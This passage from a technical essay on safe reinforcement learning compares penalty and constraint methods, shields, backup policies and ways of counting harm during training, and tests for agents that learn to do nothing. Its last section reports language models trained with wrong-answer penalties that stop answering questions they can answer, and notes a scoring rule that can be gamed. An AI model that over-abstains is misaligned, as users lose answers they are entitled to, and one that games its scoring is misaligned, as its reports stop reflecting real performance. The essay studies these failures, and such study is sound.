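| Squared excess | ρ = 4,450 | 3% | 7.72 |
| Squared excess | ρ = 44,500 | 2.1% | 6.92 |
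| Plain excess | ρ above 89 | 2% | 6.83 |
| Barrier | τ = 10 | 1.89% | 6.73 |
| Barrier | τ = 2 | 1.44% | 6.33 |

Penalising the plain excess gives exactly the right policy at any weight above the multiplier, because the penalty has a kink at the limit, where its slope jumps from zero to ρ. The disadvantage is that updates near the limit switch abruptly from seeking reward to reducing cost. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) adds that the designer doesn't know the multiplier in advance, and that a weight large enough to be safe magnifies gradient noise. Wolf and colleagues use the squared penalty, even though it leaves the policy slightly over the limit, because its smoothness lets them prove that the final policy, and not only the average over training, is close to the best and almost within the limit.

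A barrier favours caution, but the logarithm is undefined once the cost exceeds the limit, so training has to start from a policy that is already safe. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, avoid this problem by extending the barrier from just inside the limit as a straight line with slope τ. For the delivery robot, τ would therefore have to be above 89, since at a lower value the robot would do best by taking the short route every time.

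Augmented Lagrangian methods combine a multiplier with a squared penalty. The multiplier supplies the slope of 89 at the limit, so the squared term can have a moderate weight and mainly damps the oscillation.

### Two recent methods and their results

Belouadah and colleagues' method, CSPO (Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization), adds a correction to the usual multiplier whenever the cost is over the limit. The size of the correction depends on how sensitive the cost is to the network's weights. If the cost is 5 over the limit, removing the excess takes a step of 0.5 when the cost falls by 10 per unit of change in the weights, and a step of 5 when it falls by 1. A setting α between 0 and 1 determines how much of the excess each correction is meant to remove. The correction is zero when the cost is within the limit, so it doesn't change the solution of the constrained problem.

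The CSPO experiments used nine tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. In five, a simulated robot has to move fast without exceeding a speed limit, and in the other four it has to reach goals or buttons while avoiding hazards. The limit on the cost per episode was 25 in every task. The table covers six of the tasks, and each cell gives the reward and then the cost near the end of training, over five runs.

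| Task | CSPO | PPO with a simple multiplier | PPO with a PID multiplier | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (speed) | 3,232; 24.5 | 3,134; 24.3 | 3,190; 25.3 | 3,056; 19.6 |
| Humanoid (speed) | 6,497; 18.0 | 6,415; 25.5 | 6,417; 26.4 | 6,213; 18.3 |
| Hopper (speed) | 1,692; 7.1 | 607; 22.6 | 1,579; 21.4 | 1,639; 28.1 |
| CarButton (hazards) | 0.70; 23.4 | 0.52; 25.8 | −1.36; 32.7 | 0.85; 33.3 |
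| CarGoal (hazards) | 27.1; 24.0 | 27.7; 26.8 | 6.2; 24.6 | 26.7; 27.4 |
| PointGoal (hazards) | 23.8; 23.7 | 21.8; 22.0 | 6.4; 25.1 | 22.6; 26.9 |

CSPO's clearest advantage is that it ended within the limit on all nine tasks. Its lead in reward over the simple multiplier is mostly small, and for Ant and PointGoal the confidence intervals overlap. On HalfCheetah, another speed task, it earned 2,008, less than the 2,871 that an older method called FOCOPS earned at a cost of 20.3. The PID multiplier did surprisingly badly around hazards, given Stooke and colleagues' results. They had tuned its settings by hand, which may explain some of the difference.

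CSPO also recovers from violations faster than the simple multiplier. On PointGoal it took an average of 3.1 epochs to get back under the limit, compared with 7.1, and on Ant it took 5.2, compared with 14.0. But an epoch is 20,000 steps, so even the quickest of these recoveries allows a lot of unsafe behaviour. Belouadah and colleagues also warn that the correction depends on accurate estimates of how the cost responds to the weights, and that these are noisy when costs are rare. The estimates are therefore likely to be noisy for serious accidents, which are usually rare.

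Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, take a different approach with their method, IP3O (Incrementally Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization). It rewards the agent for staying below the limit and gradually turns this reward into a penalty as the cost rises. If x is the predicted cost minus the limit, the penalty is a weight η times

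- x, if x is zero or more
- α(e^(x/α) − 1), if x is negative

The two pieces meet smoothly at the limit. Further inside the limit, the incentive to reduce the cost fades, so the agent gains little from being extremely cautious. The incentive fades more slowly when α is larger.

Hazra and colleagues tested IP3O on speed tasks, Safety Gymnasium tasks with hazards, and the Bullet Safety Gym benchmark, again with a limit of 25. Their learning curves show that, with α at 0.5, IP3O kept within the speed limits and earned more reward than the other methods that did so. With α at 0.1, it earned high rewards on the hazard tasks but frequently broke the limit. In Bullet Safety Gym, with α at 1, it had the best overall safety record but gave up a little reward.

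The IP3O paper also states a theorem that IP3O has the same solutions as the constrained problem whenever η is at least as large as the multiplier. The two-route task is a counterexample. With η = 200 and α = 0.01, the robot's best accident rate is 2% + 1% × ln(89/200), or about 1.2%, and it earns 6.11 instead of 6.83. The paper's own supplement acknowledges that the penalty still acts inside the limit and restricts the reward. IP3O is therefore better understood as a way of adding a safety margin, whose size depends on η and α.

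Tuning complicates comparisons of this kind. For example, *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) searched over many settings and kept the policy with the highest return among those within a small tolerance of the limit. That is reasonable in a simulator, but on a real robot, testing each rejected setting could cause more accidents.

### What a limit on the average allows

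An average cost of 25 per episode could mean a cost of 25 every time, or nine episodes with no cost and one with a cost of 250. A constraint on the average does not distinguish between these cases. To control the cost of individual episodes, an agent must track its cost so far. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds this running total to the state and penalises episodes that exceed the limit. This makes it possible to limit the probability of a high-cost episode, or the average cost of the worst episodes. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, describe an earlier method that aims to meet the limit in practically every episode by applying an infinite penalty once the budget runs out.

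Discounting can also hide harm because, as Yu and colleagues note, a limit on discounted cost need not limit the long-run average. With a discount factor of 0.99, a limit of 0.1 corresponds to one accident per 1,000 steps if accidents occur at a steady rate. But a robot that has no accidents for 500 steps and then has one every ten steps has a discounted cost of only 0.07, so it meets the limit even though its long-run accident rate is a hundred times higher. Yu and colleagues' algorithm limits the long-run average instead. They prove that, with high probability, the total cost above the limit over T steps grows no faster than about √T, so the average excess per step shrinks towards zero.

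The guarantee also applies only to the end of training. In the example with a step size of 100, the robot spends its first 30 rounds on the short route. If each round is 100 trips, it has about 150 accidents in that time, when the limit would allow 60.

The multiplier responds only to the cost the designer records. If a sensor misses half of the accidents, a robot that meets a limit of 2% on recorded accidents actually has accidents on 4% of its trips. The speed tasks penalise speeding whether or not the robot harms anything, so a low cost in those tasks shows only that the robot kept to the speed limit.

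Finally, someone has to choose the limit d. Using 25 for every task makes methods easier to compare, but it doesn't show how much harm is acceptable in any particular task. The multiplier provides a rough check because it is the reward the agent would gain if it were allowed one more accident. For the skilled robot this is 89, about the reward for 15 successful trips on the long route. If the owner thinks that hitting someone is worse than losing 15 deliveries, a 2% limit is too high. Lowering it to 0.5% would keep the robot at the depot on half of its trips and raise the multiplier to 594, or 99 deliveries.

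## Limiting harm while the agent is still learning

Penalties and constraints teach an agent through accidents, so they cannot prevent the first ones. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) reject multiplier methods for safety-critical work because these methods cannot guarantee safety at any given point in training. Accidents may also continue after the agent becomes competent. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an unprotected agent that learned to earn a reasonable reward in a world with lava but kept violating the safety rule throughout training.

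### How many accidents the robot needs

Suppose the delivery robot has the skilled robot's accident risks, 5% on the short route and 1% on the long one, but does not know them. It could take a route 181 times and classify the route's risk as 5% if it has five or more accidents and 1% otherwise. This would misclassify either route at most 5% of the time. On average, the robot would have about nine accidents testing the short route and two testing the long one.

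The robot can do better by stopping as soon as its record is 19 times as likely under one risk as under the other. On average, this takes about 80 trips and causes about four accidents on the short route, and takes about 110 trips and causes about one accident on the long route. No test with the same error rates needs fewer trips on average. A novice still learning to drive would have many more accidents. At its initial risks of 30% on the short route and 10% on the long route, 100 trips on each would cause 40 accidents on average.

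To get below these numbers, the designer has to supply knowledge that the robot would otherwise gain from accidents.

| Protection | How it works | What the designer needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Shield | Replaces forbidden actions | The probabilities that matter for safety, or data to estimate them |
| Backup policy | Takes over near danger | A policy that can escape, and a warning that comes early enough |
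| Pessimistic model | Permits only actions that are safe under every plausible prediction | Some safe starting states, and a limit on how abruptly conditions change |
| Safe starting policy | Lets the agent begin with cautious behaviour | A good enough simulator, or demonstrations |

To be 95% sure that the risk of an accident on a route is below 2% per trip, a designer needs 149 trips without an accident. Even if the true risk is 1%, the chance of completing 149 trips without one is only 22%. The trips have to be made in reality or in a simulator accurate enough for the results to count.

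### Shields and backup policies

A shield built from the exact values of the relevant probabilities can protect the agent from its first step onward. When some of these probabilities are unknown, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use data from earlier runs or a simulator to calculate a range for each one. They then build a shield that keeps the agent within its risk limit even if every probability is at the worst end of its range.

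The shield must also look far enough ahead. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested different lookaheads in a simulated world where the agent collects rewards near a gravity well. With a lookahead of 6 steps, the final policy was unsafe in 47% of episodes and earned a reward of 24.6. With 100 steps, it was unsafe in 4% and earned 8.3, and with 200 steps, it was unsafe in 1.5% and earned 1.2.

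*Recovery RL* (2020) uses one policy to earn reward and a backup policy to steer the agent to safety when a violation is likely. It predicts violations using danger zones learned from existing data before the task begins. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) found that errors fell when the backup policy steered the robot back towards previously safe paths, whereas adding a penalty or a constraint to the robot's planner moved the errors to the corners of obstacles.

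### A cautious policy as a starting point and a fallback

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, combine a safe starting policy, a backup policy and a pessimistic model in a method called SOOPER. It works as follows:

1. The designer supplies a cautious policy, the prior policy, trained in a simulator or on old data.
2. Before each action, the agent adds up the cost so far in the episode and a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if it takes the action and then follows the prior policy.
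3. If the total is below the limit, the agent takes the action. Otherwise the prior policy chooses.
4. After the episode, the agent updates its model of the world.
5. It trains a new policy on imagined episodes from the model, then returns to step 2.

The pessimistic estimate is the model's predicted cost plus a margin for uncertainty. Suppose the limit is 10 and the cost so far is 4. For the agent's next action, the model predicts a further cost of 3, and the margin is 4 because there is little data about what comes next. The total of 11 exceeds the limit, so the prior policy takes over. If later data reduce the margin to 1, the total is 8 and the agent may take the same action.

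During training, an imagined episode ends when the prior policy would take over, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would go on to earn. This encourages the agent to find safe behaviour that earns more reward than the prior policy. The agent also gets a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain, so it seeks out data that will give it more options.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode of training. They also prove a bound on the total reward the agent loses while learning, compared with the best safe policy. Over N episodes, this loss grows no faster than about √N times a term that measures how hard the environment is to model. If that term grows slowly enough, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

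The first guarantee is much stronger than one that applies only at the end of training, but it covers only an average, so individual accidents can still happen. Wendl and colleagues leave stricter limits on particular states to future work, along with agents that learn without being reset between episodes.

The proofs assume that the world changes smoothly and no faster than a known rate, that random disturbances follow a normal distribution, and that the model's uncertainty estimates always cover the truth. The prior policy must also already respect the limit in every version of the world the designer considers possible. This may be the hardest condition to meet, because the designer has to know how wrong the simulator could be. The practical version of SOOPER measures uncertainty by the disagreement among several neural networks, which is not guaranteed to be large enough to cover the truth.

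Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER in five simulated tasks. They trained the prior policy with altered physics, such as a pole of a different length, and then continued training with the correct physics. They compared SOOPER with three other methods that started from the same prior policies, using five runs of each. SOOPER's highest recorded cost stayed within the limit in every task, and it performed at least as well as any other method that also stayed within the limit. It also worked from camera images in one task, and from a prior policy trained on 2 million recorded steps in another.

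They then trained a real remote-controlled race car, which chose an action 60 times a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, the car came to earn roughly twice as much reward as the prior policy and stayed within the cost limit throughout. A second version, with a prior policy trained on about ten minutes of recorded driving, also improved without exceeding the limit. However, the cost of hitting a tyre depended on the car's kinetic energy, so the car could touch a tyre gently and still stay within the limit.

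Further tests show why the prior policy has to do more than stop the robot. In a navigation task with a small target, one robot began with a trained policy but had a backup that only braked. It stayed within the limit but learned more slowly than SOOPER. Robots whose task policy started from scratch failed to learn within 200 episodes, even when they had a good prior policy as a backup.

### Learning when to distrust the risk estimate

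*SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) protects a robot without modelling how its world works. A neural network estimates the risk that an action will lead to a safety violation, and how much evidence supports that estimate. If the risk is too high or the evidence too weak, a recovery policy takes over. Human operators teach this policy by steering the robot away from near-failures.

Shithil and Liu tested SEVI on a real robot arm that had to plug a USB connector into a motherboard without pressing too hard or touching forbidden areas. Each method had three training sessions of three hours. The table compares SEVI with SAC, a standard learning algorithm, and with a version of the recovery method that ignores uncertainty.

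| Method | Unsafe events per session | Success rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| SAC, no protection | 49 | 61% |
| SAC with a cost penalty | 37 | 70% |
| Recovery policy, simple risk estimate | 35 | 68% |
| SEVI | 15 | 83% |

The third method used the same recovery policy as SEVI, so the difference between them comes from when they intervene. SEVI has no formal guarantee, and its network is less reliable in unfamiliar conditions. When Shithil and Liu added distracting objects and moved the cables, the share of unsafe runs it recognised fell from 82% to 57%.

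SEVI suits a designer who can demonstrate recoveries but cannot say how wrong a simulator might be. SOOPER requires the designer to know more, but it provides a guarantee. Unlike SEVI, it also tracks the cost within an episode, so it can become stricter after a high-cost mistake.

### What the agent learns from an override

A protected agent may never learn to avoid the actions that its protection blocks. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) point out in *RECREG* that an agent can get stuck proposing dangerous, high-reward actions if it treats each override as part of its environment. Their method, which combines a shield with a learned backup policy, gives every rejected action a value of zero, the lowest possible value because they assume that rewards are never negative. This builds an aversion to those actions into the agent's own value estimates.

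*Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds that the critic should learn from the action the robot actually carried out. Otherwise, if a robot proposes to drive off a ledge and the shield makes it brake, the critic may record driving off the ledge as harmless.

### What pessimism costs

Sampling asymmetry normally begins with a bad experience, but a pessimistic agent can have the same problem without one. It avoids anything it has too little data about, and so gets no more data.

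Suppose a shield allows the delivery robot to take a route only if there is 95% confidence that the accident risk is below 5%. The robot would need about 1,150 trips on the long route to meet this condition, even if the observed accident rate were 1%. This figure comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula that limits how far an observed frequency is likely to be from the true one. The robot cannot make those trips because the shield keeps the route closed until the condition is met.

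Brorholt and colleagues found this problem in their own method, which starts with a cautious shield and updates it from the agent's experience. The shield could not distinguish actions known to be risky from actions with too little data to judge. So they let the agent ignore the shield on 5% of steps and choose any action at random. Without this, agents usually stopped exploring once the shield allowed one route, and in two of the five test worlds they missed better ones. But a delivery robot that picked one of its three options at random on 5% of trips would need about 69,000 trips to collect 1,150 on the long route. Those trips would also include 1,150 on the short route and about 70 accidents in all.

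A pessimistic shield can make an agent less safe. In a simulated task where an aircraft had to avoid another plane, the shield kept the agent on an imperfect route because there was more data about that route than about safer alternatives. More optimistic shields let the agent explore further.

### Expanding the safe region

An agent can avoid taking risks at random if it can use what it learns in one place to infer something about the next. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, consider a rover on a map divided into cells. The rover knows how its moves work and starts in cells that are certain to be safe. It does not know how steep the other cells are, but it knows how much steepness can change from one cell to the next.

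Suppose the rover must avoid slopes steeper than 29°, a gradient of about 0.55, and the gradient changes by at most 0.08 from one cell to the next. If measurements show that the gradient in one cell is at most 0.40, the gradient in the next cell is at most 0.48, so the rover may go there. Two cells away the gradient could be 0.56, so the rover may not enter that cell until it has measured the one in between.

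The rover must also be able to reach a cell through safe cells and get back. It goes to the cell at the edge of the safe region whose safety is most uncertain, because a measurement there is the most informative. In a simulation with real Martian terrain, where one-sixth of the cells were too steep, Murali and colleagues' rover never entered an unsafe cell, while a rover using an older method entered one once. Their method took 0.79 seconds of computation to explore, compared with 10.73 for the older method.

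The safe region cannot always grow. If a band of dangerous ground separates two safe areas, the rover will never reach the second one, however valuable it is. *GoSafe* (2021) therefore guarantees only that its method comes close to the best result within the safely reachable set, and a better result may exist outside it. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) gives the example of a pendulum that cannot turn back, so by the time it is close enough to detect an obstacle, it can no longer avoid a collision.

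In the two-route task, the robot cannot explore gradually outward from what it knows is safe. It learns nothing about either route by staying at the depot, and it cannot try part of a trip to see whether the rest is safe. It must either risk an accident or get the information from someone else.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. They prove that, in general, an agent must either keep asking or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn, the agent can ask less and less often and still become nearly as safe as the mentor. In a follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent acts alone in situations similar to those the mentor's advice already covers and asks in all others.

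### Counting the harm

Many experiments measure safety only after training, so they miss the harm done during it. Goodall and Belardinelli, for example, report safety over the last 100 episodes. When their method has to estimate the world's transition probabilities, its guarantee begins only after enough visits to every action in every state. For a world with 100 states and five actions, a lookahead of ten steps, a tolerated risk of 1% per step and an error rate of 5%, their formula requires nearly a billion visits to each action in each state, up to a constant factor. This is a worst case, and the method met its safety target in almost all their tests, but the guarantee offers little assurance about early training. *ProSh* (2025), another shielding method, also leaves safety early in training to future work.

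Shithil and Liu count every unsafe event during training, which is more informative. But their count of 15 events per session leaves out the 50 failed runs they used beforehand to set SEVI's thresholds. The designer may be able to stage such failures harmlessly, and needs them only once, but should still count them when comparing methods.

Wendl and colleagues report the highest average cost at any point in training. This measure can show a dangerous phase that an overall average would hide, but it does not give the total number of accidents. *Recovery RL* uses the ratio of successes to violations, which a method can improve by succeeding more often without preventing any harm. A designer therefore needs to know the total number of accidents as well as how bad the worst phase was.

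### How animals limit the harm

Animals also rely on knowledge they did not gain from their own accidents. The mice that fled from an expanding dark disk had a built-in reaction that works much like a backup policy. Such reactions have a similar drawback, since freezing can stop a rat from learning to cross a shuttle box, just as a backup that only braked slowed down Wendl and colleagues' robot.

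Some animals learn by watching others. In *Observational Conditioning of Snake Fear in Rhesus Monkeys*, Mineka, Davidson and colleagues (1984) let six young monkeys watch their wild-reared parents react fearfully to snakes. Five of the six quickly became afraid of snakes, and they were still afraid three months later. SEVI's human demonstrations serve a similar purpose, although the operators have to show the robot both what to avoid and how to recover.

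Rats explore from a safe base. Eilam and Golani (1989), in *Home Base Behavior of Rats Exploring a Novel Environment*, found that a rat in an unfamiliar place spends most of its time at one or two spots and returns to them between excursions. Murali and colleagues' rover must likewise be able to return to cells already known to be safe. But the rat has no proof that its next step is safe, so it takes risks that the rover would not.

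## Checking whether the agent has learned to do nothing or to avoid too much

A delivery robot that never leaves the depot has no accidents, and neither does one that does its job safely. Counting accidents therefore cannot detect inaction, where the agent has learned to do little or nothing because acting risks a penalty, or region avoidance, where the agent stays out of an area much wider than the dangerous one.

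### A test procedure

Four tests help to detect these problems:

1. Calculate the return of an agent that does nothing, with every penalty included. If the trained agent scores lower, the owner would do better to leave it switched off. If it scores about the same, it may be doing nothing.
2. Look for a policy that scores higher under the same reward.
3. Train agents under a range of penalty weights, starting from zero, and record task success and harm separately for each.
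4. Map the states the agent visits, and compare the ones it avoids with the ones that are dangerous.

Suppose a warehouse floor has 400 cells, 20 of them wet. In a simulator, a robot trained without a penalty uses 300 cells, 15 of them wet. After training with a penalty for slipping, it uses 180 cells, all dry. It has given up 15 wet cells and 105 dry ones. If it could reach 25 of those dry cells only by crossing wet ones, avoiding the wet cells explains why it gave those up. That leaves 80 dry cells, more than five for each wet cell given up. The robot may have no reason to go there, so the designer should put a delivery in some of them. If the robot refuses the delivery, it is avoiding the cell.

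### Justified caution or failed training

The second test separates justified caution from a training failure. At a penalty of 100, the novice delivery robot is right to stay at the depot. The skilled robot would do better on the long route, so if an unlucky accident makes it stay too, its training has failed. Because both robots behave the same way, the two cases can be distinguished only by comparing the robot's policy with another policy.

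The other policy can come from a planner that calculates its actions from a model of the task. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared learning agents with a planner that controlled a building's heating. When the objective gave little weight to discomfort, the best score came from not heating at all. The planner did not start heating until the weight on discomfort reached somewhere between 0.07 and 0.11, so leaving the building unheated at lower weights is not a sign of bad training. But the planner looked only 24 hours ahead, and the learning agents started heating at lower weights than it did, so a planner's inaction is good evidence, but not proof, that doing nothing is the best policy.

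The designer can also train an agent differently and score it under the original reward. In *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019) trained a simulated four-legged robot called Minitaur to walk at a target speed. The reward was its speed in metres per second, up to the target, minus a penalty for the power it used. With a penalty of 0.003 per watt, the robot stood still at every target speed. It walked when it was trained instead under a constraint, to use as little power as possible while keeping to the target speed. The table gives scores for both training methods under the penalised reward, assuming that the penalty applied to power in watts, the unit used in the paper's results.

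| Target speed | Power standing | Power walking | Score standing | Score walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s | 36 W | 127 W | −0.11 | −0.28 |
| 0.3 m/s | 50 W | 90 W | −0.15 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 m/s | 61 W | 143 W | −0.18 | 0.07 |

The walking scores are upper limits, because any time spent below the target speed would lower them. Standing still scored higher than walking at 0.1 m/s, so the penalty was too large for the task. At 0.5 m/s, walking scored higher, but the robot had failed to learn it.

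If a better policy exists but the agent does not follow it, there are two likely reasons. The agent may not have explored enough to find it, or it may have generalized penalties from dangerous situations to safe ones. To find out which, the designer can restart training from the better policy with the full penalty in place.

| Cause | What the tests show | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct response to an excessive penalty | No better policy turns up under the same reward | Reduce the penalty, correct what it penalises, or use a constraint |
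| Too little exploration | A better policy exists, and an agent that starts with it keeps it | Begin with small penalties, reward progress, or begin with demonstrations |
| Too wide a generalisation | An agent that starts with the better policy loses it, but not if the designer removes the penalties in dangerous situations | Train on safe cases that resemble the dangerous ones, or separate the estimate of risk from the decision to act |

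These causes can also combine, with one making the agent stop and another keeping it from starting again.

### The SafeLife experiments

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a game for measuring unwanted side effects. It takes place on a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. An agent moves around the grid, adding and removing living cells, and earns points for creating patterns in blue squares, removing red patterns and reaching the exit. Fragile green patterns often lie in the way. The reward doesn't depend on these patterns, but the test measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been if the agent had done nothing.

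To discourage side effects, Wainwright and Eckersley subtracted a penalty λ for each cell that differed from its starting state. They tried several values of λ, and Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* later reported another set of sweeps, with this formula for the overall score:

score = 75 × reward + 25 × (1 − length/1000) − 200 × side effects

Length is the number of steps in the episode, up to 1,000. An agent that does nothing earns no reward, uses all 1,000 steps and causes no side effects, so it scores 0.

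In pattern creation, every agent in the later sweep scored below 0. Some earned a moderately high reward and others had few side effects, but none did both. In pattern removal, the exact penalty made little difference while it was small. Once λ passed about 0.35, task performance fell quickly and side effects dropped to almost nothing soon afterward, so no middle setting gave both good performance and few side effects.

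The 2019 results are similar. The table applies the formula to Wainwright and Eckersley's averages for levels with spawners (cells that keep producing new life at random). The scores are approximate because the measurements may be scaled differently in the two sweeps.

| Task | λ | Task completed | Side effects | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern creation | 0 | 48% | 0.27 | −15 |
| | 0.5 | 39% | 0.22 | −15 |
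| | 1.0 | 29% | 0.23 | −24 |
| | 1.5 | 3% | 0.07 | −12 |
| Pattern removal | 0 | 76% | 0.28 | 23 |
| | 0.5 | 70% | 0.23 | 7 |
| | 1.0 | 29% | 0.10 | 2 |
| | 1.5 | 1% | 0.01 | −1 |

In pattern removal, the agent with no penalty had the best score, and the one with the largest penalty did almost nothing. The drop came at a higher λ than in the later sweep, so a designer cannot assume that a λ that is safe in one experiment will work in another. An abrupt change doesn't necessarily mean the training was bad, since even a delivery robot with perfect estimates changes its behaviour suddenly at penalties of 89 and 594.

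In the navigation task, the agent failed in a different way. It only had to reach an exit, and could go through fragile green patterns or through yellow ones that soon grew back. Without a penalty, it reached the exit 64% of the time. With λ at 0.1, it reached the exit only 6.7% of the time, and its side effects rose slightly, from 0.62 to 0.65. The agent was still moving, since an agent that stopped would have had almost no side effects. In the later sweep, larger penalties tended to reduce the damage, but agents did not reliably learn to take the yellow route at any weight.

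Much of the trouble came from the penalty counting changes the agent had not caused. In levels with spawners, cells change whatever the agent does, so the agent received large penalties, which it could reduce by destroying new growth. In pattern removal, raising λ from 0 to 0.5 increased the disruption of yellow patterns from 0.09 to 0.91.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, made progress with a different penalty called attainable utility preservation. They gave the agent a second, automatically generated goal and trained a network to estimate how well the agent could achieve that goal after each action. The penalty was λ times the difference between the estimates for the chosen action and for doing nothing at that step. Smashing a pattern tends to change what the agent can achieve later, while a step it can easily reverse changes little.

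In pattern creation with spawners, this agent earned 111% of an unpenalised agent's reward, with 39% of the side effects and 67% of the episode length. Applying those percentages to the unpenalised agent in the table above would raise its score from −15 to about 29, although the two experiments used different levels and training. The results were weaker elsewhere. In an easy version of pattern removal, the new penalty prevented only a quarter of the side effects, and the old one did much better.

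The new penalty could also cause inaction. Turner and colleagues normally raised λ to 0.1 during training. With a final value of 0.5, the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

### Robots that learn to stand still

Designers of walking robots penalise effort to prevent jerky, wasteful movements, but a robot can also reduce this penalty by standing still. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained ANYmal, a robot the size of a medium dog, in simulation. They found that small penalties on the joints' torque and speed led to unnatural movement, while large ones led to standing still. Standing still was a local optimum, meaning that any small change in behaviour lowered the score, even though walking well would have scored higher.

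Their remedy was to multiply the effort penalties by a factor that started at 0.3. After each round of training, they raised this factor to the power of 0.997, which moved it closer to 1. It reached about 0.41 after 100 rounds, 0.76 after 500 and 0.94 after 1,000. The robot first learned to move, then to move efficiently. They suggest choosing the starting factor by checking whether the robot tends to stand still during the first 100 rounds.

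*Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) described the same problem in another four-legged robot and raised the penalties steadily from zero. *GeCCo* (2025) also started some penalties at zero but tied them to the robot's skill. A robot that completed at least ten stages of its task moved up a level, which increased the penalties, and one that completed fewer than five moved down. A schedule based on skill is safer than one based on time, because a slow learner does not face the full penalty before it can walk.

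Other designers changed the reward for the task. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022), the robot earned its task reward only for being at the target at the end of an episode. It could save effort without losing that reward, as long as it arrived on time. But discounting makes later penalties count for less, so the robot gains by delaying its walk. A robot that stands still at the beginning of an episode may reach the target later, so the designer should watch the whole episode.

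A robot can also learn to avoid falling by stopping. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) reports that robots trained from scratch tended to halt in front of stepping stones and balance beams, and that a reward for following the commanded speed never overcame this. A bonus for keeping the forward speed within a range around the commanded speed addressed the problem.

The designer can also penalize standing still. One team in *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics* (2019), a collection of solutions to a contest with a simulated skeleton, multiplied the penalty for not moving by eight, up to a limit of 12. Standing still then scored slightly below zero, while walking at the right speed still earned 10. In a dangerous task, such a penalty can make waiting score lower than an accident, so the designer should compare the two.

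A robot that does nothing sometimes only needs more training. In *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots* (2021), a robot had learned to stand still by about epoch 500, and then began to walk. A designer who stopped training at epoch 500 would have wrongly concluded that it had settled on doing nothing.

### Language models that stop answering

For a language model, inaction usually means abstaining, or answering "I don't know". Developers encourage some abstention to reduce false answers. A common reward is +1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns p − λ(1 − p) on average. This is positive only if p is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% when λ is 1 and 80% when λ is 4.

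Some abstention that looks excessive is therefore correct. *TIAR* (2026) objects that with λ at 1, the threshold stays at 50% however hard the questions are. At that threshold, a model with a 40% chance of being right should abstain, even if its developer would prefer an attempt. The paper instead varies the reward for abstaining, from 1 when all the model's attempts at a question fail to 0 when half of them succeed.

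Models penalized for wrong answers can stop answering questions they can answer. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a small model on school mathematics, where 70% of its answers were right at the start. If the model could not tell easy problems from hard ones, it would earn more by abstaining on all of them once λ, the penalty for a wrong answer relative to the reward for a right one, exceeded 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. Below that threshold it abstained on 1–3% of problems, compared with 2% before training. At four times the threshold it abstained on at least 99%, including problems it had always solved before, for which answering would still have earned more than abstaining.

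Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) isolated the cause in a similar case in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on a mix of easy and hard trivia questions, chosen so that answering everything would lose points on average, and tested it on 500 other questions that it could answer well. Within ten training steps, the median probability that it would answer one of these fell from almost 1 to below 0.01. When forced to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time.

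They then repeated the training without the rewards and penalties for the hard questions, and the model kept answering the easy ones in all three runs. So in the original training, penalties for wrong answers to hard questions had taught the model to abstain on easy ones too. The model had begun by answering nearly everything, so the original problem was not a lack of exploration.

Once the model had stopped answering, lack of exploration kept it silent. Developers usually add a term to the objective that pulls a model back towards its original behaviour, but both this pull and the push from the reward contain the factor a(1 − a), where a is the probability of answering. The factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but about 0.008 when it answers 0.8% of the time, so both almost disappear. In a single run, a larger model stayed silent for about 6,000 steps before it began answering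 again.

The average reward can hide the fact that a model has learned to avoid answering questions. The reward rises towards zero as the model stops losing points, so the training curve looks like steady improvement. Developers should plot the share of questions answered alongside the average reward.

As a remedy, Che and colleagues propose making the model answer every question during training and report its confidence. After training, a separate rule withholds answers whose confidence is too low. They scored confidence with the Brier rule, which subtracts the squared difference between the reported confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). They also rewarded correct answers, because under the Brier rule alone a model can get the maximum score by answering every question wrong and reporting zero confidence. In the smaller model, the share of questions answered after this filtering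 rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%.

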